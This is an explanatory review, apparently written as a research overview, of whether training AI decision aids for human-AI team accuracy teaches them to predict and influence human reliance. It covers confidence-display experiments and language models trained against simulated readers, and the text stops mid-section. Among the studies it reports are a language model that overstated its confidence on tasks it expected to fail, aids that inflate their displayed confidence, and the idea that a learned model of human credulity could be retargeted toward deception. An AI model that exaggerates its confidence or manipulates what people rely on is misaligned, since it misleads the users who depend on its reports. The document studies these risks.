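# Does Training AI to Improve Human-AI Team Accuracy Teach It How to Influence People?

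## The argument and the ideas it rests on

A decision aid is an AI system that advises a person who makes the final decision, in fields such as medicine, finance and criminal justice. Designers can train an aid to maximize its own accuracy or the accuracy of the person using it. Training for the person's accuracy rewards the aid for getting people to follow its advice when it is right and ignore it when it is wrong. One argument is that an aid trained this way must learn what influences people and when, and that this knowledge would be useful for deceiving them as well as helping them.

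For example, a doctor looks at a chest X-ray and sees no pneumonia. An AI aid estimates the chance of pneumonia at 80% and displays that figure. The doctor mostly ignores the aid when it shows 80% but usually follows it when it shows 95%. A designer who has noticed this considers showing 95% instead.

The confidence displayed on the screen may differ from the aid's own estimate. Confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the answers are right, so about 80% of the answers given at 80% confidence are correct. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) defines calibration relative to a grouping of cases, which can be fine or coarse. An aid that gave every patient the hospital's average rate of pneumonia would be calibrated over all patients as a group, but useless for telling which patients are more likely to have it. The designer who shows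 95% gives up calibration in the hope of better decisions.

People can err by following wrong advice, which is called over-reliance, or by rejecting correct advice, which is called under-reliance. Both terms describe what a person does. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) distinguishes reliance from trust, which is an attitude. For example, a doctor may distrust an AI aid and still rely on it at the end of a long shift.

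Team accuracy is how often the final decision made with the aid is correct. As a made-up example, suppose the doctor and the aid disagree on 100 X-rays, and the aid is right on 80 of them, but the doctor cannot tell which 80.

| | Aid shows 80%; doctor follows 30 times | Aid shows 95%; doctor follows 90 times |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 24 | 72 |
| Wrong advice followed (over-reliance) | 6 | 18 |
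| Right advice rejected (under-reliance) | 56 | 8 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 14 | 2 |
| Final decision correct | 38 | 74 |

The higher number nearly doubles team accuracy on these cases and triples over-reliance. When Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou tried a change of this sort on real people in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (2022), participants' accuracy rose. A doctor who followed the aid every time would score 80. To get past 80, the display would have to persuade the doctor when the advice is right and leave the doctor skeptical when it is wrong, and one inflated number can't separate the two cases.

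### Why designers began to train for the team

In *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020) used a simple model to show why the most accurate AI may not make the best adviser, contrary to what designers used to assume. A person sees a recommendation with its confidence and either accepts it or solves the problem alone. A correct decision earns 1 point and a wrong one loses β points. Solving the problem alone takes effort, which subtracts λ points, and the person is then right with probability *a*. A rational person who treats the confidence as the probability that the recommendation is correct will accept it whenever the confidence is at least *a* − λ/(1 + β). For a person who never errs, with λ = 0.5 and β = 1, this threshold is 0.75. Below the threshold, the person ignores the recommendation, so the AI's accuracy there doesn't help the team. If the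 AI can't be accurate everywhere, it should therefore be accurate when its confidence is above the threshold.

Bansal and colleagues then trained classifiers directly on the team's expected score. On a task of predicting deaths in hospital, a linear classifier lost 0.4 points of its 88.1% accuracy, while the team's expected score rose from 0.694 to 0.760. But this gain depended on the scoring method. The expected score reflects how much probability the classifier puts on the right answer; when the researchers counted only whether decisions were right or wrong, the team's score fell from 0.800 to 0.765. The experiment also used the acceptance rule in place of real people, and the researchers hoped to replace the rule over time with detailed models of individual people's behavior.

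Team accuracy still matters even though AI has improved. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone, by about half a standard deviation. But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the pair did worse than the better of the two, by about a third of a standard deviation. The studies differ widely, so the averages predict little about any one application, but they do suggest that a good deal of accuracy is lost when people and AI work together.

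Better-calibrated confidence scores have not fixed this. Nalisnick and colleagues describe user studies in which calibrated scores helped people no more than uncalibrated ones. One explanation they give is that the person often has information the AI lacks, so a score that is right on average can still be the wrong one to combine with what this person knows. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about numeric confidence and adds that it can make over-reliance worse. Some designers have therefore started to use training to decide what the screen shows. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) tested a learned policy for choosing when to show people supporting information. People's accuracy under this policy matched or beat their accuracy when they chose for themselves.

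### The argument in five steps

1. Team accuracy depends on when people follow the aid, as well as on how often the aid is right.
2. People misjudge advice, and where they do, the best display depends on how they respond to it.
3. A reward for team accuracy therefore favors a system that learns how people respond.
4. That knowledge does not depend on the goal for which the system learned it.
5. With enough variety of tasks and people in training, the knowledge becomes general.

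A line of algebra shows how the steps connect. Write *p* for the chance that the aid's answer is right, *q* for the chance that the person's own answer is right, and *f* for the chance that the person follows the aid, given what it shows. If the person follows right and wrong advice equally often in cases of this sort, the final decision is correct with probability

*f*·*p* + (1 − *f*)·*q* = *q* + *f*·(*p* − *q*).

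For the X-rays, *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.2, so raising *f* from 0.3 to 0.9 raises the team's accuracy from 0.38 to 0.74. A more accurate aid has a larger *p*, but this barely improves the team's accuracy if *f* is close to zero. The team does best when *f* is high in cases where the aid is more likely to be right than the person, and low in cases where the person is more likely to be right. A response model is anything learned that predicts how *f* changes with the display, whether it is a separate program or implicit in the aid.

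People differ in how they read the same number, and Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, put a formula to the difference. They showed 200 people an AI's confidence and asked them to judge whether the AI was right. The formula converts the confidence *c* that a person sees into the accuracy *v* that the person believes in. It works in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong:

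log-odds(*v*) = *b* + *w* · log-odds(*c*).

Here *b* is baseline trust and *w* is sensitivity to the number. The average participant began with *b* = 0.60 and *w* = 0.69, so they would read a displayed 80% as about 83%. A wary person with *b* = −0.60 and the same sensitivity would read it as 59%. For both to believe 80%, the aid would have to show the average participant 76% and the wary person 95%. With a rule for updating *b* and *w* after each answer, the formula matched 75% of people's judgments.

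A response model is worth learning only if people's responses are regular enough to predict, and some are. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), a study of only 27 people, those whose first answer differed from the AI's switched to the AI's answer 81.8% of the time when they were least confident in their own and 35.9% of the time when they were most confident. In a larger experiment with 577 people, *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), Anthis, Cha and colleagues showed participants ten attempts by an AI tool and then had them bid for the chance to use it. The average bid fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five.

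Designers already write such regularities into training by hand. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) states that team performance "critically depends" on accurately modeling how people use advice, and proposes a rule for it. Under this rule, people who are confident enough keep their own answer, and the rest follow the aid with a probability that rises the more often it agrees with people on cases where they are confident. An aid optimized against this rule can get people to rely on it in hard cases by agreeing with them on cases where they feel sure. The third step of the argument is a stronger claim, that the reward would favor learning something like this rule even if no designer had written it in.

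The algebra shows that the knowledge an adviser needs does not depend on its goal. Team accuracy rises with *f*·(*p* − *q*), so an adviser who wanted the team to be accurate would try to raise that quantity. One who wanted the person to be wrong would try to lower it, and one who earned a fee for every recommendation followed would try to raise *f*. All three need to know how *f* responds to the display. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) studies the fee case by putting a language model in the role of an agent that earns money whenever a user hands it a task, whether or not it succeeds. The model reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail.

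A reward like that directly encourages distortion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* raises a similar concern about ordinary training on human feedback, which may reward models for manipulating users. Team accuracy is a better target, because a display that leads someone to accept a wrong answer lowers the score. The argument still applies, because it concerns what the system learns as it is trained to score well.

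Several researchers have noticed that understanding people is useful for both honest and dishonest purposes. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) found that the amount of detail in an AI's answer and the confidence of its phrasing can shift what people believe, and warned that malicious actors could exploit this. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, lists the ability to infer other people's beliefs among the preconditions of deception and notes that this ability also supports coordination. The closest early statement of the whole worry is in Kumar and Garrabrant's *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019): "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space." They were writing about artificial general intelligence, and were partly concerned that a small mistake in building a system with a good model of human psychology could produce one that uses the model against people. They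 also conceded that such models are hard to avoid, because even a task like designing a city's transit system carries information about the people it is for.

The last step, on generality, is a guess about how the aid learns. An aid that advises only radiologists at one hospital can rely on what it learns about their local habits, such as a distrust of any figure under 90%. If it also advised programmers and loan officers, it would have to learn many more such habits, and at some point it may be easier to learn what they have in common.

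### How strong a conclusion

People who accept only some of the steps end up with different conclusions, and the word "model" tends to hide this.

The weakest conclusion is that the system holds some response model. It requires only the first three steps, and a response model can be very simple. Li and Steyvers's two numbers are one, and so is the fact that people follow higher numbers more often. Someone could accept this conclusion about every decision aid in use and see no danger in it.

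A stronger conclusion is that the model can be retargeted, meaning used for a goal other than the one it served in training. This requires the fourth step and a way for the model to be used for the new goal. An operator might change the reward, a bug might flip a sign, or the system itself might start pursuing another goal and use what it has learned. A retargeted model could still be small. A table of how doctors at one hospital respond to displayed percentages would help someone mislead those doctors about X-rays but would be nearly useless elsewhere.

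The strongest conclusion is that the system has a general model of human credulity, meaning people's readiness to accept a message whether or not it is true. Such a model would predict which falsehoods a stranger would accept on an unfamiliar subject, and in what wording. This conclusion would matter most for deception in general, and it depends on all five steps.

Training an aid to reduce over-reliance can teach it about people's credulity. When the person is more likely than the aid to be right, the aid should lower *f*. To do that well, it has to predict when the person would otherwise accept a wrong answer. In use, this prediction concerns doubtful answers, because an aid that could identify its answer as wrong could change it. In training, though, the designers usually have the correct answers, so a system trained on people's past decisions can learn which wrong answers they accepted,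 under what display, and which they rejected.

There is plenty of this behavior to learn from. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence, 76 of which it got wrong. When people saw the model's answers directly, they adopted the wrong ones more often than not. Experts in a familiar game are harder to mislead. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) recorded 1,440 decisions by experienced trivia players on whether to adopt suggestions from AI teammates. The players missed right suggestions (3.9% of opportunities) more often than they gave up a right answer for a wrong one (1.7%). Asked which element is midway between boron and fluorine, players said nitrogen, and they kept that answer when one AI teammate proposed carbon at 93% confidence and another agreed with them. But when the players started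 with a wrong answer and one of the AI teammates repeated it, they failed to adopt the right suggestion 64.5% of the time. An aid trained for team accuracy would benefit from predicting all of these responses, including that agreement makes a mistaken person harder to persuade.

There are three objections to the argument's scope. The first is that these response models stay narrow, containing a few numbers about how people react to a percentage and nothing about why they believe things. The second is that the models are specific to their task, so what a system learns from doctors reading X-rays doesn't work for other questions and other people. The third is that designers can confine the response model to a display layer, a component that controls how the AI's own estimate is shown to the person, so that the rest of the system cannot use the model.

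## Learning from past decisions how to set displayed confidence

One way to build a response model is to record how people react to advice and fit a program to the records. Vodrahalli and colleagues did this in 2022, in an early demonstration that a learned response model can be used to set the confidence an aid displays. Their system is small enough to examine part by part, so it is a good example for checking how much information about people such a model contains.

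### The recorded decisions

Participants answered two-choice questions by moving a pointer along a scale. Each end of the scale stood for one answer and the middle for complete uncertainty, so the pointer's position showed both their answer and their confidence in it. A marker then showed the AI's advice on the same scale, and participants could move the pointer again. Higher confidence raised their pay when they were right and lowered it when they were wrong.

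The study used four tasks of 32 questions each. Participants judged which of two periods a painting came from, which of two US cities a photograph showed, whether a Reddit comment was sarcastic, and the income level of a person in US census data. The "AI" advice was actually the average of answers from earlier participants who had worked without advice. It was roughly calibrated and less confident on hard questions. The researchers told participants that the advice was about 80% accurate, but never told them which answers were right.

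| Task | Participants | Decisions | Accuracy before advice | Accuracy after advice | Accuracy of the advice alone | Decisions revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art periods | 68 | 2,176 | 63.7% | 75.5% | 90.1% | 52% |
| Cities | 79 | 2,528 | 70.7% | 77.1% | 87.5% | 56% |
| Sarcasm | 49 | 1,567 | 72.7% | 76.1% | 78.1% | 35% |
| Income | 50 | 1,600 | 70.1% | 73.6% | 78.1% | 48% |

A revision here means any noticeable move of the pointer, even one that leaves the answer the same. On all four tasks, people would have done better by copying the advice every time. Under-reliance therefore lowered their accuracy, and a more persuasive display could have helped.

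### Predicting who will revise

Since people left their answer alone about half the time, the researchers split the prediction in two. One small neural network predicts whether a person will revise at all. A second predicts how far the pointer will move if they do. Each has about 600 adjustable weights, and both take the same 12 inputs:

- the person's confidence in their first answer
- the confidence of the advice
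- whether the advice agrees with the first answer
- the two confidences again, each with a minus sign if the advice disagrees (two inputs)
- whether the person expects the AI or the average person to do better on the task
- age
- sex
- education level
- self-reported social status
- experience with programming
- how large a part the person thinks AI plays in their life

None of these inputs describes the content of the question, so the networks can't distinguish a question about a Baroque painting from one about a sarcastic comment, or represent why someone finds one wrong answer plausible and another absurd. They also have no input for whether the advice is right. When the researchers plotted the first network's predictions, the chance of a revision was highest for advice that was confident and wrong. Most first answers were right, so wrong advice usually contradicted them, and people react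 to a confident contradiction. This pattern can arise without the network having learned how to mislead people.

The researchers tested both networks on participants whose data they had left out of training. The first network had a ROC-AUC above 0.81. This is the chance that it gives a higher probability of revision to a randomly chosen decision that a person revised than to a randomly chosen one that a person left alone. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking would score 1. The second network had an R-squared of 0.73, meaning it accounted for 73% of the variation in how far people moved the pointer when they revised a decision. The left-out participants had answered the same 32 questions as everyone else, so these scores measure prediction for new people but not for new questions.

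### Fitting the display

The next step was to choose a rule for turning the aid's own confidence into the displayed one. Let *A* be the aid's estimate in log-odds, positive if it favors one answer and negative if it favors the other. The display shows

*g*(*A*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−sign(*A*)·(α|*A*| + β))).

The sign term keeps the recommended answer the same. For that answer, the rule is just a straight line in log-odds:

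log-odds(displayed) = α · log-odds(own estimate) + β.

The parameter α controls how fast the displayed confidence grows with the aid's own confidence, and β adds a fixed amount that sets a minimum. Neither can be negative. With α = 1 and β = 0, the aid displays its actual confidence. With α = 1 and β = 1, an estimate of 60% appears as 80%, an estimate of 90% appears as 96%, and the displayed confidence is never below 73%.

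To choose α and β, the researchers froze the response model and replayed the recorded decisions through it. For each decision, they computed what the display would have shown under the current α and β. The first network then gave a probability *a* that the person would revise, and the second gave the revised answer *r*₂. With *r*₁ for the first answer and *y* for the truth, the quantity to minimize was

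(1 − *a*)·*L*(*r*₁, *y*) + *a*·*L*(*r*₂, *y*),

summed over all the decisions. *L* is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the person puts on the right answer. It punishes confident mistakes heavily, so the target is close to team accuracy but not identical to it. Because the networks are differentiable, the researchers could calculate how a small change in α or β would change the total and adjust both step by step.

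A made-up case shows which way this pushes. A participant is 60% sure of an answer, and the advice disagrees. Suppose the response model predicts that at a displayed 65% there is a 30% chance that the participant revises, dropping to 50% confidence in the first answer. At a displayed 90% there is a 70% chance that the participant revises, dropping to 25%. The expected losses, where lower is better, are:

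| | Aid shows 65% | Aid shows 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| Advice is wrong | 0.57 | 1.12 |
| Average, if 80% of such advice is right | 0.79 | 0.61 |

The bolder display nearly doubles the loss when the advice is wrong, but it does better on average because the advice is usually right. With these numbers, the two displays do equally well when about 60% of the advice is right. Below that, the optimization would favor the more modest display.

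Fitting the model to the real data produced a large β. This makes the displayed confidence rise sharply as soon as the aid slightly favors one answer, so weak advice looks fairly strong. The result fits how the researchers had seen people respond to advice. *Worse AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance*, an article from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, reports that people changed their answers and confidence far more often when the advice came with 80 to 90% confidence.

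Everyone gets the same curve, which is a compromise. Vodrahalli and colleagues also worked out what an aid should show if a person's response to its advice were known exactly. Suppose someone follows advice only when the confidence shown exceeds their own by more than 10 points. If they are 70% sure, the aid's confidence is 75%, and both figures are accurate, they will ignore the better answer. Showing 81% would fix this. Someone who is 55% sure would follow the advice at 75% anyway, so the aid doesn't need to inflate its confidence for them. The fitted curve can't treat these two people differently because its only input is the aid's confidence.

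### Tests on people

The response model predicted modest benefits. If the advice were about as accurate as in the original data, the new display would raise final accuracy by 1.9 points and the share of decisions revised by 9.1 points.

For the main test, the researchers recruited 50 people in the US for each of the four tasks and randomly assigned each person the original or the modified display. The modified display improved accuracy and confidence in the right answer on nearly all the tasks, though the share of decisions revised rose by only 3.3 points. The gains were larger for art and cities, which the researchers attributed to the better advice on those tasks. In the formula for team accuracy, the gain depends on how much more accurate the advice is than the person. That difference was 26 points for art and 17 for cities, but only 8 for income and 5 for sarcasm.

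The researchers then tested the curve fitted to US data, unchanged, on people in the UK, with 50 participants per task. Final accuracy was 8.5 points higher with the modified display on art and 1.7 points higher on cities, so the curve carried over to at least one similar country. In the combined US and UK results, the accuracy gain had a p-value of 0.009, meaning that a difference this large would appear about 9 times in 1,000 if the display had no effect. The evidence that confidence rose was far stronger.

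An effect on accuracy therefore seems likely, but its size is very uncertain. The 8.5-point figure is the difference in final accuracy between two groups of about 25 people each, and groups that small can differ a lot before they see any advice. In a follow-up on the art task with 100 people in four groups, the groups' accuracy on their first answers ranged from 63.2% to 70.3%.

The follow-up also weakens the case that the response model mattered. Two of the groups saw a confidence marker fixed at either 0.95 or 0.50, on a scale where 0 is unsure and 1 is certain, so the marker gave no sign of which answers were doubtful. After an adjustment for differences in people's first answers, accuracy rose by 29.1 points with the strong fixed display, 28.5 with the fitted curve, 26.5 with the weaker fixed display and 19.0 with the original advice. The adjustment inflates all four figures because it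 gives rare first answers as much weight as common ones; the raw gains were between 10 and 17 points. The fitted curve did lead people to revise more often. But a designer who knew only that people follow confident advice could have improved accuracy on this task about as much without training anything.

Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledged that they hadn't tested experts such as clinicians, and that their advice was generally better than the people receiving it. They also assumed that each person's way of responding to advice was fixed. Participants got no feedback on individual questions, so they had little chance to discover that the displayed confidence was exaggerated. Li and Steyvers did tell people after each judgment whether the AI had been right. People accepted 62% of an overconfident AI's wrong answers in the first ten of 50 rounds but only 19% in the last ten, which suggests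 that a display fitted to people's first reactions could go out of date within an hour.

### Later tests of altered confidence

The experiment closest in subject to the 2022 study got the opposite result. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked people to identify cities from photographs with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The AI was equally accurate for all three groups of 42 people, but its average displayed confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. Its advice improved people's accuracy by 11.9 points when the confidence was calibrated, 7.2 points when it was too high and 6.5 points when it was too low.

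Their analysis found that the overconfident display had two effects. People followed more advice overall, which added about 2.9 points, but they also accepted a larger share of the wrong advice (41% instead of 28%), which subtracted about 6.2 points. The AI in this study was much less accurate than the 2022 study's advice on cities, so any extra advice people followed was more likely to be wrong. That may explain much of the disagreement between the two studies, although they also differ in how they changed the displayed confidence and how many answers people could choose from.

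Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, altered the numbers with a response model that they took from psychology instead of learning it from past decisions. Prospect theory, an account of how people judge risks, holds that a stated probability *p* feels like

*w*(*p*) = *p*^γ / (*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ)^(1/γ).

The researchers used γ = 0.71, a value from a survey that included US respondents. At this value, a stated 90% feels like 79% and a stated 10% feels like 17%. Their display approximately inverted the formula, so an estimate of around 80% would appear as roughly 90% and feel like about 80%.

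Nizri and colleagues tested this on 150 people deciding whether to cancel an outdoor activity because of rain and 175 people deciding whether to approve loans. In both settings, decisions tracked the AI's predictions more closely with the corrected numbers than with calibrated ones, while calibrating the AI without the correction made little difference. People didn't report greater trust in the AI. So the 2022 finding that reshaped numbers influence people's decisions held up in new settings and with a different formula. Whether the gain in accuracy held up is unclear, because the study measured how closely decisions followed the predictions, not how often those decisions were right.

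Another approach changes the displayed confidence without exaggerating it. Suppose an AI's 70% is an average over two kinds of case. When the person already feels fairly sure, the AI's answer is right 90% of the time, and otherwise it is right 50% of the time. An aid that takes the person's confidence as an input can show the figure for the case at hand, and both figures are accurate. This is called multicalibration with respect to the person's confidence. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) argues mathematically that ordinary calibrated confidence can prevent even a rational person from making the best decisions, and that this kind of multicalibration is enough to remove the obstacle.

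*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) reports a study of 703 people that tested the idea with a card game. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed the color of a card drawn from the pile, then saw the AI's confidence and could change their guess. The researchers used data from 302 earlier players to adjust the confidence the AI displayed. With the adjusted numbers, players made the best available guess about 2 percentage points more often. The evidence for this gain was strong for players whose first guess was already the best one, but weak for those who needed correcting. The gain is smaller than the 2022 headline figures, but it didn't require the AI to overstate anything.

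*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) seems to make a much stronger case for calibration, but it tested a different kind of miscalibration from the 2022 curve's. Among 184 people solving logic puzzles, accuracy rose by 20 points on puzzles where the AI's confidence was calibrated and by 2 points where it was not. The miscalibrated cases paired wrong answers with high confidence and right answers with low confidence, expressed in words instead of numbers. The 2022 curve raises the confidence displayed for weak advice, but it never makes the aid's more confident advice look weaker than its less confident advice. The puzzle study therefore shows how much people lose when high and low confidence are reversed, but provides little evidence about uniform exaggeration.

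*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (November 2026) suggests that the best display also depends on when the designer measures success. In its experiment, 300 novices judged whether images of white blood cells showed signs of cancer, practiced with an AI that was 94% accurate, and then worked alone. During practice, one group saw the AI's original probabilities, which were too cautious for such an accurate system. Another saw calibrated probabilities, which were mostly near 0% or 100%, and a third saw only the AI's answers. Accuracy improved by about 3 points in all three groups, but only the group with the cautious display became better calibrated, with its calibration error falling from 0.063 to 0.041. People in that group had become less extreme overall, without learning which cells were hard to judge. A designer might inflate the displayed confidence to improve decisions during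 use, or shrink it to help people judge their own certainty better afterward.

### Whether the display misleads people

Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledged that "in our experiments, the AI can mislead the user," and said their methods were not currently suitable for practical use. They said they wanted to show that designers should take human behavior into account. Elsewhere they were more hopeful, describing the modified confidence as a nudge and arguing that the method could be deployed if the designer could model people's responses accurately enough. A more accurate model would make the exaggeration more useful, but the displayed confidence would still be exaggerated.

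*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* rejects covert misreporting. It proposes keeping the AI's calibrated probability available to the user and stating the purpose of any altered version. But disclosure can change how people respond. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told participants whether their AI was overconfident or underconfident and gave them feedback on each practice answer. With the overconfident AI, 74% of participants recognized the problem, up from 26%, and participants accepted less of its wrong advice. However, they also trusted its answers less and rejected more of its correct advice, and their overall results did not significantly improve.

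## Training language models against a simulated reader

Vodrahalli and colleagues' aid could adjust only one number on a scale. An aid built on a language model answers in sentences, and many features of a sentence affect how much people rely on the answer. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that people read an unhedged statement as confident, and that human raters often prefer confident-sounding answers whether or not they are correct. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) found that longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers even when the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate. When the researchers matched the wording to the AI's own confidence, people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

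An answer can also appeal to authority. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analyzed 489,283 exchanges between people and chatbots. Among answers with checkable claims that users responded to, 31.9% appealed to research, experts or some other outside authority, but only 1.33% included a web address. Users questioned or disputed 28.7% of the answers in this group. They tended to do so more often when an answer appealed to authority or hedged, although conversation records can't show whether the wording was the cause.

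A curve with two parameters can't control all of this, so researchers have trained the language model itself. They build a simulated reader, a program that predicts whether a person would accept an answer or decide correctly, and reward the language model for text that gets the right response. The simulated reader is a response model that the designers can examine and then delete when training ends. The language model keeps whatever it learned about wording in billions of weights, which are much harder to examine.

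### A speaker and a listener

*LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) sets up a game between two language models. The speaker answers a trivia question in a sentence or two that should convey how confident it is and why. The listener decides whether to accept the answer.

The researchers collected ten responses to each of 10,000 questions and replaced the answer in each response with a placeholder, so that the listener could judge only the phrasing. The listener gave each response a probability of acceptance, and the researchers counted it as accepted if the probability was above the median. They then ranked the four possible outcomes:

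1. The answer is right and the listener accepts it, or the answer is wrong and the listener rejects it (equally good).
2. The answer is right but the listener rejects it.
3. The answer is wrong but the listener accepts it.

This ranking treats over-reliance as worse than under-reliance. The researchers used 13,785 training pairs, each made of two responses to the same question with different ranks. Preference training adjusts the speaker's weights to make the higher-ranked response in each pair more likely relative to the lower-ranked one. If the speaker gives the same answer twice, once with "I'm certain" and once with "this is a guess", and the listener accepts only the first, training favors "this is a guess" when the answer is wrong and "I'm certain" when it is right. The speaker doesn't have the correct answers, so to do well it has to base its wording on whatever signs it has that it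 might be wrong.

To test the result on people, the researchers recruited five online workers and presented the answers as coming from a teammate in a trivia game. They left out questions whose answers the workers already knew.

| | Original speaker | Trained speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 31 | 30 |
| Right answers rejected | 6 | 7 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 32 | 17 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 10 | 24 |

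The workers accepted 47% fewer wrong answers from the trained speaker than from the other speaker, and almost as many right ones. Their decisions to accept or reject were correct 69% of the time, up from 52%. Each speaker gave 37 right answers, so the improvement came from how the trained speaker expressed its answers, not from better knowledge. The test was small, with five people and about 80 questions per speaker, but the drop in accepted wrong answers was statistically significant.

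The trained speaker hedged more when it was wrong and gave more detail when it was right. It also began to say it didn't know. On a larger automatic test, one trained speaker gave no answer to about 25% of the questions, up from under 1% before training, although all of its training examples had included an answer. The original speaker had been right on only a third of those questions, compared with 62% of the rest.

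When the trained speaker was right, it could sound authoritative to the point of rudeness. Asked for the month of the attack on Pearl Harbor, the original speaker attributed its confidence to a made-up memory of reading about the event in school. The trained speaker answered December with 100% confidence and gave the reason "Pearl Harbor. Duh." Stengel-Eskin and colleagues warned that people might find this tone off-putting.

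They also trained a speaker without a listener, only to prefer right answers to wrong ones. Its phrasing separated the two less well than that of the speaker trained with the listener. For the smallest speaker, the ROC-AUC of the listener's acceptance probabilities was 0.54 before training (0.5 would be guessing), 0.58 after training on correctness alone and 0.74 after training with the listener.

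The listener was an ordinary language model that had not been trained on human decisions. The designers prompted it to pretend to know nothing about the world and to accept an answer if it sounded confident. They had therefore supplied the theory that people accept confident answers, and the model only had to recognize confident phrasing. The test with people suited this theory because the workers had little besides the phrasing to judge by.

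### Rewarding the reader's forecast

Unlike most one-sentence answers, a paragraph makes many claims, each with its own chance of being wrong. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, dealt with this by scoring the reader's beliefs instead of the text. After reading a paragraph, the reader gets a question on its topic and assigns a probability to each possible answer. The language model is linguistically calibrated for that reader if those probabilities are calibrated.

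Band and colleagues trained a language model with 7 billion weights in two stages. They first had it write many paragraphs on the same topic, and another language model summarized these into one paragraph with confidence statements based on how often each claim appeared. A claim in 90% of the paragraphs would become a confident claim in the summary. Training on these summaries taught the model to state its confidence within ordinary prose. The second stage used reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely when they earn a higher reward. The main reward was

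log *f*(*y*),

where *f*(*y*) is the probability that the simulated reader gives to the right answer *y*. The reward is −0.11 if the reader puts 90% on the right answer, −0.69 at 50% and −2.30 at 10%.

The simulated reader consisted of two smaller programs. One listed the paragraph's answers to the question, and the other gave each answer a probability. Both learned to imitate a larger language model playing the part of a reader, so they weren't trained on human decisions either. The researchers also penalized the writer for straying too far from its original behavior, to keep it from exploiting mistakes in the simulated reader.

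The researchers thought a small simulated reader would be enough because reading is "not a fundamentally hard task". If a paragraph lists possible answers with percentages, the reader only has to find them. The researchers acknowledge that many of the trained model's confidence statements are plain percentages. In a short biography of the racing car designer Rory Byrne, for example, the model gave 75% confidence that he had worked for teams like Ferrari and McLaren, and 90% that he had won several design awards.

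The training also worked on people. Crowdworkers who read the trained model's paragraphs made better-calibrated forecasts than those who read paragraphs from a model trained for factual accuracy, and their forecasts were at least about as accurate. The researchers had told all readers, human and simulated, to ignore what they already knew about the answers. Under those conditions, assuming that people believe the percentages they read is nearly enough to predict how they respond. That assumption would be less adequate for a doctor who weighs the text against an X-ray, or for vague phrases that people interpret differently. Band and colleagues suggest studying such phrases so that designers can tailor confidence statements to particular groups of users, which would require knowing more about those users.

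### Hints trained on human decisions

Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, fitted their simulated reader to real people's decisions. Their method, HD-RL, uses recorded decisions, as the 2022 confidence study did, and generates text, as the two later systems do. Participants judged whether a person or an AI had written a short social media post. The aid showed them two to six hints, each beginning with "Look for", that directed them to features of the post, but it gave no verdict.

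The researchers collected 2,260 Reddit posts from before ChatGPT's release and had a language model summarize each one and write a new post of the same length from the summary. They used 60% of the posts to build the simulated reader, 25% to train the hint writer and 15% for the final test. Three commercial language models wrote the first hints.

Over four months, 2,452 volunteers made 21,263 decisions about whether a human or an AI had written each of 2,712 posts, and learned the right answer after each decision. They were right 51.3% of the time, which is close to chance. They correctly identified 61.2% of the human posts but only 41.2% of the AI posts, so they answered "human" about 60% of the time almost regardless of who had written the post.

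#### The simulator

To predict these decisions, the researchers gave each post and its hints to Qwen 3.6, an open language model with 27 billion weights, and recorded 5,120 numbers from its last layer, which encode what the model extracted from the text. Five small networks learned to convert these numbers into the probability that a person would say "AI", and the simulator averages their predictions. Each network has about 1.3 million weights, compared with about 600 in each network of the 2022 study. The researchers kept Qwen's weights fixed, so the small networks only had to learn from the 21,263 decisions how to use features that Qwen already had.

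On posts it wasn't trained on, the simulator predicted 71.0% of individual decisions correctly. Shu and colleagues compare this with a ceiling of 72.9%, the score for always predicting the majority's answer to each combination of post and hints. No predictor that ignores who is answering could score higher on those data, because people disagree about the same post. But the researchers had only about four decisions per combination, and four coin flips match their own majority about 69% of the time on average. The ceiling is therefore a rough guide to how much of people's behavior is predictable.

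A more useful comparison is with a version of the simulator that was given the post but not the hints. It predicted 60.8% of decisions correctly, hardly better than always guessing "human", which would be right about 60% of the time. Nearly all of the full simulator's advantage in accuracy came from the hints, so it had learned something about how advice affects people's decisions, not just which posts confuse them.

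#### Training the hint writer

For each new post, the hint writer, also based on Qwen 3.6, produced eight sets of hints. The simulator estimated *q*, the chance that a person who saw the post with those hints would decide correctly, and the reward was

*r* = max(1 + log *q*, −5).

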